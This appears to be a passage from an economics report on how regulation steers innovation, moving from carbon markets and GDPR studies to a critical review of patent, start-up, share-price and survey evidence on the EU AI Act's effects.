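Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because of tax, and carmakers sell in different mixes of countries. Suppose one company makes 80% of its sales in Europe and another makes 20% there. If European fuel taxes rise by €0.20 a litre, the average price paid by the first company's customers rises by €0.16, and the average paid by the second's rises by €0.04. Researchers can then check whether the first company shifts its research more than the second does.

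Companies facing higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. They also tended to keep patenting in the same fields as before and to follow the research going on around them. This supports the climate model's argument for acting early, because a company that has spent decades on petrol engines needs a stronger push to leave them. However, the study sorts patents by type of engine, so it counts a more efficient petrol engine as dirty even though it cuts emissions. Fuel prices also rise for reasons other than tax, and companies may respond differently to a tax they expect to last.

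The EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, is a more direct test of regulation. It requires more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants to hold a tradable permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The rules cover only plants above a certain size, so a company with one large plant is in the scheme, while a company with the same total output spread over several small plants may not be. In *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) used this difference in coverage to pair regulated companies with similar unregulated ones with similar patenting histories.

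One study found that Europe's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by 36.2% at the 3,428 regulated companies it could match with similar unregulated ones. Spread over all 5,500 or so regulated companies in the data, the increase is 9.1%. But these companies file few of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the scheme raised the European total by less than 1%. It accounts for only about 2% of the surge in low-carbon patenting after 2005.

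Regulated companies did not cut their other research to pay for this, and their patents on other technologies rose very slightly. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked at 12,000 companies likely to supply or buy the relevant technology, and found no convincing sign that they had responded. The largest regulated companies often have no similar unregulated company to be matched with, so the estimates are a poor guide to the scheme's effect on them. The study also covers only the first five years of the scheme, which the EU has tightened since.

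The weak overall effect is not surprising, because permits cost only about €10 a tonne on average between 2005 and 2009. European power stations emitted about 355 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Even if power companies passed on the full cost, permits added about a third of a cent to the price of a kilowatt-hour, which cost industry about seven cents, a rise of 5%.

Companies also had an easier way to comply than inventing something. Much of the early cut in emissions probably came from running gas-fired power stations more and coal-fired ones less. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits had a similar result. Patents on equipment to control sulphur dioxide fell sharply after permit trading replaced the older rules in 1995, although the efficiency of some equipment improved for a few years. Tradable permits save money by letting companies choose the cheapest way to cut pollution,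 which is often an existing method.

Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, studied 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 and found that industries innovated more when the industries whose knowledge they build on had innovated. A growing market did not have that effect. If this holds generally, funding research should do more to steer innovation than creating customers for it.

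This conflicts with the French result that companies patent more when demand rises, and perhaps with the study of fuel prices. The conflict may come partly from the studies measuring different kinds of demand. An industry that sells more of everything has no particular reason to change what it makes, while more expensive fuel makes one kind of car less attractive than another. Hötte's industry averages can't distinguish between these two kinds of change in demand.

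### Chinese police contracts and AI firms

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied AI directly, using data on Chinese police contracts for face-recognition software and on the software that the winning firms later produced for government and commercial customers. Like any purchase, a contract brings a firm money and a reputation. It can also give the firm access to video from police cameras, which it can use to train its algorithms and could hardly get elsewhere.

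To separate the effect of the data from that of the contract itself, Beraja and colleagues compared contracts from police forces that had many surveillance cameras with contracts from forces that had few. Firms with contracts from the camera-rich forces later developed substantially more commercial software. An algorithm trained on police video to recognise faces can also recognise customers in a shop or employees at an office door, so government purchasing pushed the commercial market in the same direction.

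The comparison is good but not perfect, because police forces with many cameras may also choose more promising firms or pay for more ambitious work. The study counts software products, which is a poor measure of their quality. It also can't show what these firms and their engineers would otherwise have built, so it is better evidence that a government can strengthen one kind of AI than that the country gained overall. The count also leaves out the harm from the mass surveillance that produced the data.

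### The price of moving scientists

Governments that want more research on a neglected subject usually have to persuade scientists to leave another one. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money this takes. He studied grant competitions at the US National Institutes of Health, some of which invite proposals on a topic the agency has chosen. He compared the chosen topics with scientists' earlier work to estimate how much more money it took to attract those whose work was less similar. It took a substantial amount to persuade a scientist to change topic even slightly.

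Competition for grants makes the problem worse, because scientists have to prepare before they know whether they will win. In an invented example, a biologist can apply for a $1 million grant in a familiar subject with a one in five chance of success, so applying is worth $200,000 on average. The agency wants proposals on another disease, and learning enough to write one would cost the biologist $100,000 in lost time and papers. If the odds are the same, applying for the new grant must be worth $300,000 on average to compensate, so the award has to be $1.5 million, or $500,000 more than the familiar grant.

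With 40 applicants and eight awards, the agency pays an extra $4 million, which equals the 40 scientists' total loss from switching. The winners can spend the extra money on research, so it isn't necessarily wasted. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the grants' higher cost.

Grants from Britain's Alignment Project to people who already work on AI safety just pay for more of that work. To take one, a chatbot designer at a large AI company would have to give up a salary and access to computers that few public grants could match. Students who haven't chosen a subject give up the least by moving into AI safety, so funding doctoral places probably redirects more people per pound, though results take years.

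### The Porter hypothesis

Supporters of regulation often argue that it pays for itself. In the 1990s the Harvard economist Michael Porter argued, later with Claas van der Linde, that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to invent things that offset the cost of complying. Economists now distinguish a weak version of this Porter hypothesis, that such rules spur invention, from a strong version, that the invention leaves companies better off than they would have been without the rules.

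Suppose a rule costs a chemical plant €10 million a year, and its engineers, looking for a cheaper way to comply, find a process that saves €4 million a year on raw materials. That supports the weak version, but the rule still costs the plant €6 million a year. If the process saved €12 million, the strong version would be true for this plant. Critics could object that a company would already be looking for a process that valuable. But Porter and van der Linde argued that managers have limited time and information, so a rule can draw their attention to waste they had overlooked.

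The studies give the weak version much more support:

| Rule | Did invention move the way the rule intended? | Did invention cover the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| US car emission limits | Yes, though every carmaker faced the rule | No estimate |
| Phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals | Yes, patents on substitutes more than doubled | No estimate |
| Higher fuel prices | Yes | No estimate |
| EU carbon market | Yes, but less than 1% of the European total | No estimate, though other research did not shrink |
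| GDPR | Slightly: new apps asked for less sensitive data | Probably not, judging by new apps and investment |
| French labour rules | Changing invention was not the aim | No |

Evidence on the strong version is mixed. Desmet's review cites some studies in which environmental regulation was associated with higher productivity and others in which it reduced productivity and profits. The phrase "well-designed" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since supporters can blame a bad result on the design of the rule.

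Even if the weak version holds, a rule can raise one kind of invention while lowering the total, which advocates of AI regulation tend to overlook. A company that moves ten engineers from a new product to a compliance tool may file more patents on compliance tools, and someone who counts only those patents would conclude that the rule had spurred innovation. Calel and Dechezleprêtre checked for this by also counting other patents. Few studies of AI rules will be able to do the same, because AI companies keep much of their best work secret.

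### What carries over to AI

The carbon market had little effect on total low-carbon invention in Europe because the companies it regulated mostly used low-carbon technology that others had invented. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to the inventors themselves. A few companies train the most capable models, so a rule that shifted their research by a tenth would matter far more than a similar shift among cement producers.

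The AI rules, however, have no equivalent of a carbon price, under which a company pays for each tonne it emits and so saves money with every reduction. Their extra duties all apply at once above 10^25 FLOP, much like the French rules at 50 workers. The French study suggests that some developers would stop just short of the threshold, and that those who crossed it would do so by a wide margin to make the duties worthwhile. But a French company can stay at 49 workers and remain profitable for decades, whereas an AI developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP while its rivals use ten times as much will probably lose customers unless it finds a more efficient method.

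The app study suggests that newcomers may bear much of the burden of a rule, and that nobody will notice the products they never launch. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models should do less of this damage than the GDPR, because they don't apply to most companies that adapt an existing model. The Act's postponed duties for high-risk uses will reach many more small companies, so they are more comparable to the GDPR.

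None of these studies' estimates of effect size can be applied to AI. The fuel-price study spans decades and the carbon-market study five years, while AI companies can change their research plans in months. Most of the studies measure innovation by counting patents, which works better for engines and chemicals than for AI models. The GDPR studies had trouble finding a comparison group of people whom the law did not affect. The same problem will arise with the AI Act, because a developer may change the one model it sells worldwide to satisfy European rules.

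Beraja and colleagues' result applies most directly, since it is about AI. It suggests that a government can steer developers by offering them data they can't get elsewhere. For example, a health service could give developers supervised access to its scans on condition that they build diagnostic tools for diseases the market neglects. The software might then spread to commercial uses, as happened in China. A European health service would have to comply with the GDPR.

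## Statistical studies of the EU AI Act

A difference-in-differences study needs a date when the rule began to matter. The GDPR has a fairly clear one, May 2018, but the AI Act arrived in stages over more than five years, while other conditions affecting AI companies were also changing.

| Date | The law | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes rules on uses of AI | Venture capital is near a peak |
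| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases ChatGPT; central banks are raising interest rates |
| September 2023 | Negotiators are arguing about general-purpose models | The EU adopts its €43 billion Chips Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Interest rates start to fall |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | California's SB 53 follows in January 2026 |
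| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | The EU has just postponed the duties for high-risk uses |

Most studies measure the Act's effects from April 2021, because that is when companies could first read a draft. *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schaake, 2021) describes that draft as a plan to regulate "high-risk" uses. The draft did not yet include the duties on general-purpose models, and a company training a language model in 2021 had no reason to expect a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Studies that cover only the period around 2021 therefore cannot measure the effect of those duties.

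The date a study assigns to the Act can even reverse its result. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) tracks a published index across 27 countries. The median country averaged about 2.7 in 2018–20, −3.5 in 2021–23 and 7.4 in 2024–25. A researcher who dated the Act from 2021 and stopped in 2023 would report a fall, while one who dated it from 2024 would report a rise. Neither result would be evidence of the law's effect. The index's values before 2021 also differ between two downloads of the same data.

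### Patents after three EU laws

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) is the largest study so far, with a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. It compares the yearly average number of patents before and after three laws or programmes, in the field each one affects: computer security and encryption for the GDPR (about 120,000 patents), climate technology for the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme announced in December 2019 (938,000), and neural networks, machine learning and knowledge systems for the AI Act (102,000).

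| Programme and field | Years compared | EU | US | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy technology | 2015–17 with 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | 2016–18 with 2019–21 | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% |
| Green Deal: batteries | 2016–18 with 2019–21 | +55.2% | +40.1% | +124.9% |
| AI Act: core AI | 2016–20 with 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |

The number of European patents did not fall in any of these fields, and it grew faster than the number of American ones in climate technology and AI. Tomić and Dragičević point out that the EU backed those two fields with industrial policy (subsidies and other support for chosen industries), but the GDPR came with no such money. They conclude that rules paired with industrial policy redirect invention, and that Europe's lag behind the United States has other causes.

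In a growing field, the lack of a decline in patents is weak evidence that a law had no effect. Suppose a country's AI patents would have grown from 100 to 250 a year without a new law, but grew to only 198 with it. The law reduced patents by about a fifth, even though the count almost doubled.

The comparison with the United States is more informative. Tomić and Dragičević write that the EU did not lag "the United States or other comparators", but the last column of the table shows that the rest of the world grew faster than the EU in all four rows. The Green Deal rows also count 2019 as a year after the programme began, although the Commission announced it only in December of that year.

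### One year of AI patents

The AI comparison treats 2021 as its only post-proposal year, but nearly four months of that year came before the proposal. Companies often file in Europe up to a year after their first application elsewhere, so some of the 2021 patents cover inventions from 2020 or earlier.

It also compares that one year with the average of the previous five, which produces a large increase for any field that is growing steadily. If patents start at 100 and rise by 28% a year, the first five years average 174 and the sixth is 344, an increase of about 97%. At 23% a year, the increase is 78%. These are almost exactly the European and American figures, so the whole result would appear if European AI patents had been growing by 28% a year and American ones by 23%, with no change in growth rate in 2021.

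Tomić and Dragičević checked their results by pretending that each programme had begun three years earlier, and they still found an effect of the AI Act. They interpret this as companies anticipating the law, which is possible, since the Commission published an AI strategy in 2018. But such a result is usually read as a sign that the two groups were already on different paths.

They also built a synthetic EU, a weighted mix of the United States (50%), Britain (22%), South Korea (19%) and Switzerland (10%). After the proposal, the real EU's AI share was 3.8 percentage points above the synthetic one. To see whether chance could explain this gap, they repeated the exercise for each of the 11 countries in their comparison group as if it had passed the law. The EU's result ranked seventh of the twelve, near the middle, which gives a p-value of 7/12 (0.583). With only twelve entries, even the top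 rank would give 1/12 (0.083), so the test could not have met the usual 5% standard whatever the law's effect.

The synthetic EU also matched the real one only loosely before 2021. Its typical error was 0.050. If that is in the same units as the effect, it equals 5 points, which is larger than the effect. The results for the other two programmes are no firmer. The GDPR estimate was −4.6 points, ranking third of twelve (p = 0.25). The Green Deal estimate was +12.4 points, with an error of 0.122 beforehand, and Tomić and Dragičević decline to interpret it as an effect. They concede that a single year also rules out strong claims about the AI Act, but in their conclusion they still count AI among the fields in which the EU did better after the law.

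Their explanation for AI is that inventors respond to an accumulating signal from Brussels. They measure the signal by counting EU policy documents on AI, of which there were 17 between 2005 and 2023, and find that the count predicts patents much better than the proposal of the Act does. Each extra document is associated with about 52% more AI patents, after allowing for a steady trend. This is much more likely to be because both series rose sharply in the same years than because inventors responded to the documents. Officials write strategies about a technology because it is growing, and the number of AI conferences would probably have predicted patents just as well. Once the regression includes the documents, the estimate for the Act itself turns negative, though it is not statistically significant.

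### Whether subsidies made the difference

The study's claim about industrial policy pairs the AI Act with the Chips Act, but the Chips Act became law in September 2023, so its subsidies could not have paid for patents filed in 2021. The subsidies also go more to semiconductor manufacturing than to machine learning. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, is a more plausible source of funding because it started in 2021, but that left very little time for a grant to lead to a patent.

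The data also cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of industrial policy. Tomić and Dragičević report a correlation above 0.95 between the two in both the AI and the climate case, so they describe the results as the effect of a package. The main remaining evidence is the contrast with the GDPR, which their own work undermines. They worried that the raw counts included many trivial patents, so they repeated the comparison for "high quality" ones, which they define as patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three.

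| Field | EU growth, high quality | US growth, high quality | EU lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology | 70.9% | 44.2% | 26.7 |
| Climate technology | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| Core AI | 126.7% | 104.9% | 21.8 |

On this measure, the EU's lead is largest in privacy technology, the field without industrial policy. If the filter is reliable, subsidies were unnecessary, which contradicts the subsidy explanation. Without the filter, only the raw counts remain, and in those the GDPR looks harmful.

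The filter is a doubtful measure of quality because it counts a patent shared by a French and a German company but not one shared by a Californian and a Texan company. EU research grants often require partners from several countries, so the grants could increase the number of patents that pass the filter without any change in quality. Tomić and Dragičević attribute Europe's lag in the raw counts to low-quality "domestic-only filings", but all of these applications went to the European Patent Office, which is a foreign office for American companies.

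### The 1.7 per cent

In 2023, the EU's research and development spending as a share of GDP was 1.40 percentage points below that of the United States, compared with 0.82 points below in 2005. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, Tomić and Dragičević estimate how much of the gap each of six factors explains. Capital-market fragmentation accounts for 51%, industry composition for 48%, public research spending for 34%, venture capital for 12%, market size for 8% and regulation for 1.7%. The shares overlap, so they add up to about 155%. The 95% confidence interval for regulation runs from −4.0% to 9.7%, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

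This is decent evidence that regulation in general isn't the main reason for the gap. Even the top of the interval would be about 0.14% of 2023 GDP, or some €23 billion a year, which is a real loss but a small part of the gap.

The study provides almost no evidence about the AI Act, which was not in force in any of the 19 years studied. It measures regulation with the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which covers barriers to competition such as licensing rules and state ownership. The index was not designed to measure data protection or AI law. Some effects of regulation may also be counted under other factors, such as Europe's fragmented capital markets, which are partly the result of 27 countries having their own rules on insolvency, securities and tax.

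The EU also looks worse on research spending than on patents. After the AI Act proposal, the EU's spending rose from 2.13% to 2.22% of GDP (up 4.4%), while American spending rose from 3.21% to 3.55% (up 10.5%). The American share also grew more than twice as fast as the European one after the GDPR and the Green Deal. Tomić and Dragičević reply that the gap was already widening and did not widen faster at any of the three dates. This is a fair defence of the laws, but by the same reasoning, a patent lead that was already growing can't count in the AI Act's favour.

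They also use the patents to question the idea that Europe loses its AI talent to America. Each year, 22 to 47 more AI patents have an American inventor and a European applicant than the reverse, though that difference fell by more than half between 2018 and 2022. The method classifies inventors by where they live, so it counts a Dutch researcher who moved to California as an American inventor and can't detect the emigration that people worry about.

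### Start-ups, share prices and medical devices

By contrast, a thesis completed in December 2025 found that the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after April 2021. It applied difference-in-differences to more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023 and listed in Crunchbase, a commercial database. The result held in several checks, including comparisons with the rest of the world. The GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect on the same measure. The thesis attributes the fall to uncertainty about the coming rules and the expected cost of complying with them.

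The release of ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation, because the American boom that followed it falls within the study period. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after the release, small companies multiplied fastest in places that already had the most AI activity. If the same holds between continents, American foundings would have grown faster than European ones even without the AI Act. A difference-in-differences estimate would then be negative for Europe even if more Europeans were starting companies than before.

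Funding may also matter. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* reports that European venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the decade before the Act, against 0.7% in the United States. Start-ups in the EU depend on American investors to close the gap, and those investors may have dropped distant deals first when interest rates rose in 2022. Crunchbase also tends to add companies once they raise money, so young European firms may be missing from the last years of the data.

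Knowing when in those years the gap opened would help, because a gap that opened in late 2021 would be hard to attribute to ChatGPT, and one that opened in 2023 would be hard to attribute to the Act. An even better test would compare EU start-ups making hiring or credit software, which the 2021 draft classed as high-risk, with EU start-ups making games or translation tools. Interest rates and ChatGPT affected both groups, but the draft proposed heavy duties only for the first.

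Investors' reactions are easier to date. An event study compares the change in a company's share price around an announcement with the change expected from the movement of the rest of the market. If a share normally moves in line with the market, and it rises 2.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, the other 1.5% is attributed to the news. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, applies this method to the April 2021 proposal for the Act. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring for AI jobs earned higher returns. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with experience of complying with earlier rules. Company size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain it.

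The paper attributes this to a rise in the value of "jurisdictional capital", meaning knowledge of how to operate under EU rules. The result is about who would gain from the Act, and those gains can have opposite implications for innovation depending on their cause. An established company's shares can rise because the law will improve its products or because it will keep competitors out. The paper compares listed companies with one another, so it can't show whether the Act was good or bad for the industry as a whole. Event studies also work best when the news is a surprise, but the press had published a leaked draft the week before.

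In health care, *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, patent filings and venture funding over six years. It found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act's announcement, except in the OECD's data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

One would expect a null result whether or not the Act eventually matters to device makers, because its duties for AI in medical devices won't apply until August 2028. A different EU law, the Medical Device Regulation, began to apply on 26 May 2021, five weeks after the AI Act was proposed, and immediately changed the approval process for the whole industry. That law could easily explain any change in European approvals after that spring, and it could also have hidden a small effect of the AI Act.

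### How start-ups could fall while patents rise

The seemingly contradictory results of the patent study and the start-up thesis come from mostly different periods. The patent comparison ends in 2021 and the start-up data run to 2023, so the two share only the first months after the proposal. European AI patents could have risen strongly in 2021, and European AI foundings could have fallen behind American ones in 2023, without either having much to do with the Act.

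A fall in start-up foundings and a rise in patents could also both reflect the Act, because different companies are involved. Most start-ups never file a patent, while large companies file many. In an invented example, 1,000 new start-ups a year file 100 patents between them and established companies file 900. If foundings drop by 20% and established companies file 10% more patents, the country loses about 20 patents and gains 90, so the total rises from 1,000 to about 1,070.

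A regulation can cause both changes at once. Ion, in *Assessing the Impact of AI Regulation on Business Adoption Rate*, cites an estimate that complying with the Act through technical standards would cost smaller companies at least about €200,000 a year. That is 20% of revenue for a company that earns €1 million and 1% for one that earns €20 million. Fewer founders would then enter the market, and existing companies would face less competition. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that the Act would probably raise barriers to entry, which might make profits more secure for companies that succeeded in the EU. Secure profits can pay for research, and the share-price result is consistent with this explanation. But the paper also predicted that the market would become less innovative over time, since protected companies have less need to invent.

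If this happened, counting patents would make the Act look better than it is. Nobody has yet tested this with data on start-ups and established companies over the same years.

### What would identify an effect of the general-purpose rules

Comparing Europe with America is the wrong way to study the effects of these rules, because they apply to any model placed on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. Britain is unsuitable for the same reason, though it may serve for studying how businesses adopt AI, as in Ion's comparison with France. Companies outside the EU are paying attention to the Act. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cited the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States.

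The natural comparison is between models on either side of a threshold. Researchers would need the training compute of every substantial model, with its release date, its developer and whether the weights are public. They could then divide the releases into four periods:

- before December 2023, when negotiators settled the rules;
- from then until August 2025, when companies knew the rules but did not have to follow them;
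- the year in which the duties applied without enforcement;
- the period since 2 August 2026.

If developers avoid the systemic-risk duties, models should start to cluster just under 10^25 FLOP, as French companies do at 49 workers. The counts will be small, which makes avoidance hard to distinguish from chance. If earlier trends predicted 20 models just below the threshold, chance would often move the count by four or five, so 24 models would not be evidence of avoidance, but 30 would be fairly convincing. Tens of models may soon pass the threshold, which would make the test more feasible, but a model could also fall just below it because its developer found a way to train it with less compute.

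A second test could compare how often developers publish model weights above and below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which open models lose their exemption. If the share of open models fell above the threshold after August 2025 but held steady just below it, the rules would be a likely cause. Commercial secrecy could produce the same pattern if it grew fastest among the largest models, so it would help to include Chinese developers that don't offer their models in the EU as a comparison.

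Release dates could show a smaller effect. Under the Act, models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A cluster of releases in July 2025 would mean that developers hurried to qualify, and its size would give some idea of how burdensome they expected the duties to be.

Outside researchers have a harder time measuring whether the Act has moved research towards safety. They would need monthly figures, starting before December 2023, on how many people and how much computing power each company assigns to testing and safeguards. Companies rarely publish these figures, but the AI Office can ask for them and could let researchers study them in confidence.

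The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses only six days before they were due to apply (Washington Examiner, *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, 2026). The delay also offers a way to study the Act's effects. If the prospect of compliance had been holding back start-ups in hiring or credit software, the number of these start-ups should recover relative to other European AI start-ups as the delay became likely and then certain. Finding no recovery would be hard to interpret, because founders who treat the delay as temporary may not respond much.

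Patent data will be the last to become available, because the European Patent Office normally publishes an application 18 months after the invention's first filing. Inventions first filed after the duties on general-purpose AI models began to apply will start to appear in February 2027. Those first filed after enforcement began will start to appear in February 2028.

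## What developers say in surveys and interviews

Researchers can ask developers how regulation has affected their work without waiting for patent data. Developers say that a rule cost them money, delayed a product, or changed what their company works on. Press reports often don't distinguish between these effects. A start-up that pays a consultant and releases its hiring software three months late because of a rule is still making hiring software. If the rule leads it to switch to making games, regulation has changed the direction of its work.

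### Three studies and who paid for them

The most widely reported figures come from *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (The App Association, 2025). The App Association, a trade group for small technology firms, commissioned the polling company TechnoMetrica to survey firms in the EU, Britain and the United States. Semafor covered the results that October in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025).

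For *AI Act Impact Survey*, Liebl and Klein (2022) asked European start-ups what they expected from the draft Act. Both worked for appliedAI, a Munich-based initiative that promotes the use of AI, and AI associations from six countries took part in the survey. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) drew on interviews for the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German charity.

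| | The App Association | Liebl and Klein | Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 557 technology firms with up to 250 staff, 22% of them British | 113 start-ups and 15 venture capital firms | 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, from companies and civil society |
| When | August–September 2025 | October–December 2022 | September–October 2025 |
| Main question | Whether developers had to remove or downgrade features to comply with EU rules (the published results omit the exact wording) | "What impact do you foresee for your company", and how it would respond | Open conversation about the Act and its effects |

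The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, contributed to the 2022 survey and supported the Bertelsmann study, so the two are not fully independent.

### What compliance costs

Liebl and Klein asked start-ups to estimate the cost of meeting the rules for high-risk AI, after showing them the Commission's own estimates. These were €193,000 to €330,050 for a company of 50 people with no quality management system (written procedures for designing and checking products), and €159,000 to €202,000 for one with such a system. Of the 63 start-ups that answered, half gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000, and about a fifth expected to pay more. One French start-up with four people replied that the cost was "not estimable". People who have to guess an unfamiliar number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, so the answers are weak support for the Commission's figures.

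The firms in the App Association's survey expected to pay much less. The largest group, 43%, expected to spend $5,000 to $25,000 or 50 to 200 hours of staff time a year. Another 26% expected up to $100,000 or 500 hours, and 5% expected more. For the median firm, $25,000 is about 1.2% of its $2.15 million revenue. That firm had 55 employees, close to the 50 in the Commission's example, so size doesn't explain the difference. The 2022 figures included the cost of setting up a quality system and certifying a high-risk product, which many small firms will never need to do.

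Actual compliance effort also seems to have been modest so far. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people about turning the AI Act into software requirements. Seven of them spent under ten hours a month on obligations such as the Act and the GDPR. Only one organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements, so the hours will probably rise.

The App Association's headline figure is far higher. The App Association estimates that delays cost small European technology firms $109,000 to $375,000 a year each. Firms did not report these sums. Most of the total is money that firms supposedly fail to save because AI models reach Europe late. The calculation takes the median firm's operating costs, $1.75 million, and multiplies them by four shares:

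0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.1785

The formula multiplies a firm's operating costs by the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share that face delays (60%), the share of savings that depend on the delayed models (an assumed 50%), and the share of losses that firms can't avoid through workarounds (an assumed 70%). A year's delay then costs about $312,000. But the formula leaves out how much AI saves, so it treats all of a firm's operating costs as money that AI could save. Firms that had saved anything reported a median saving of 8.9%. Including that figure cuts the year's loss to about $28,000 and the estimated total to between $38,000 and $90,000.

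### Delay

Nearly six in ten European developers surveyed said regulation had delayed their products, 14% of them "significantly". In the United States, which has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, 44% said the same, though most called the delays moderate. If roughly 44% of small technology firms would say this anywhere, Europe's stricter rules explain about 14 percentage points of the European figure.

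The developers' answers were about regulation in general. When TechnoMetrica polled them, the AI Act's bans had applied for seven months and its duties on general-purpose models for a few weeks. The heavier duties for high-risk uses did not apply. When asked what caused delays, 21% of developers named compliance and approval processes, 18% privacy and security rules, and 16% uncertainty. Only 1% named human oversight, a central requirement for high-risk AI. The GDPR is therefore more likely than the AI Act to have caused most of these delays.

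Sixty per cent of firms also said they get new AI tools later than firms in other regions, but the delay depends on when suppliers such as Apple choose to launch in Europe.

### Changes of plan

There is much less evidence that rules changed what developers work on. The best-known figure is that 35% of European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules, while 60% had not and 6% were unsure. About half of the 557 firms surveyed develop AI, so the 35% is roughly 100 companies. Some were probably British, and EU rules apply to British firms only for what they offer in the EU.

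Of the firms that made changes, 63% changed how they handle data, 61% changed safety checks and 33% added or expanded disclaimers. Few firms would remove a safety check to comply with a law, so many of the 61% probably added checks, as lawmakers intended. Changing a feature is therefore not always a loss, and a company can drop one feature from its chatbot without switching to a different kind of product.

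In the 2022 survey, 51% expected the Act to slow their AI development, and about 12% were considering stopping it or moving it out of the EU. The survey's summary gives 16% for the second figure, perhaps because the 113 start-ups could choose more than one answer and gave 142 in total. The start-ups were forecasting the effects of a draft, and the high-risk duties described in the question still don't apply.

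One start-up made AI for music and for hospitals, and was developing a system to warn intensive care staff when a patient's brain pressure was likely to rise. Certifying the system as a medical device would cost €300,000 to €400,000 and take about a year, even without the AI Act. With the Act's requirements added, the company was seriously considering giving up high-risk work to focus on the creative arts, "which is also fun, but it won't save lives". It had already cancelled a model for predicting how much blood hospitals would need, because the hospitals' data protection officers had no means of giving it access to the training data. The company blamed the GDPR for that cancellation.

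Investors can steer a start-up before it writes any code. One of the 15 venture capital firms told Liebl and Klein that it had moved its first significant high-risk European investment to the United States because of the risk of such rules. Other firms advised founders to avoid the high-risk sector. The move is better evidence than a forecast because it has already happened, but a company can change its legal home and keep the same product.

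Hacker and colleagues report that some companies deliberately limit or avoid high-risk AI. They don't say how many, and the interviews they quote there are mostly about customers who hesitate to buy.

Chief executives report larger effects. Data Centre Solutions' *UK CEOs push ahead with AI as European rivals struggle with regulation* reports that 42% of French chief executives and 35% of German ones had cancelled an AI project because of regulation, against 21% in Britain. Dataiku, which sells AI software, surveyed 500 heads of large companies in four countries. ITPro's *UK firms are pulling ahead of EU competitors in the AI race* attributes the cancellations to regulatory uncertainty, which is not quite the same as a rule forbidding a project. Most large companies use AI more than they develop it, so these answers may not reflect developers' experience. The survey also counts a company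 that cancelled one of its 50 AI projects the same as a company that cancelled all of them.

The largest of these surveys covers researchers, but it has little on this question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey sent to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. Of the respondents who named a worry, 4% wrote about regulation, a category that includes people who want more of it. The survey ran in June and July 2024, just before the Act entered into force.

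These studies show that regulation sometimes changes what developers work on, but not how often. None covered what teams did instead, or whether the threshold of 10^25 FLOP had altered a training run at the companies that train the largest models. It would be more useful to ask which project a team last dropped, why, and what the same engineers did next. The survey of German app developers came close by counting those who had shelved a finished app.

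### Who answers, and what they want

The App Association published its survey results along with demands for lighter rules. Its summary opens with delays and downgraded features but omits two results more favorable to regulation. Of the firms surveyed, 61% expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption. And 59% thought additional rules would strengthen innovation, while 15% thought they would weaken it. Perhaps these firms had clearer rules in mind than the ones they face now.

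Wording can also bias answers. The 2022 questionnaire offered "neutral impact" but described it as the costs of compliance outweighing the benefits, so founders who thought the two would balance had no suitable answer.

Firms with a grievance have more reason to answer a questionnaire about regulation. Liebl and Klein heard from 113 start-ups, out of 1,600 in Europe by one estimate. About a third of the 113 had not looked at the Act before. On the other hand, these surveys, like the survey of app developers, miss anyone who gave up altogether.

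Business leaders' forecasts about regulation tend to follow the news. In a survey of 300 American business leaders by the law firm Littler, the share who expected changes in AI policy to affect their operations rose from 42% to 84% in a year. The share who expected changes in diversity rules to do so fell from 84% to 38% over the same year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Policy Concerns Leapfrog DEI Worries in Survey of Executives* (2026).

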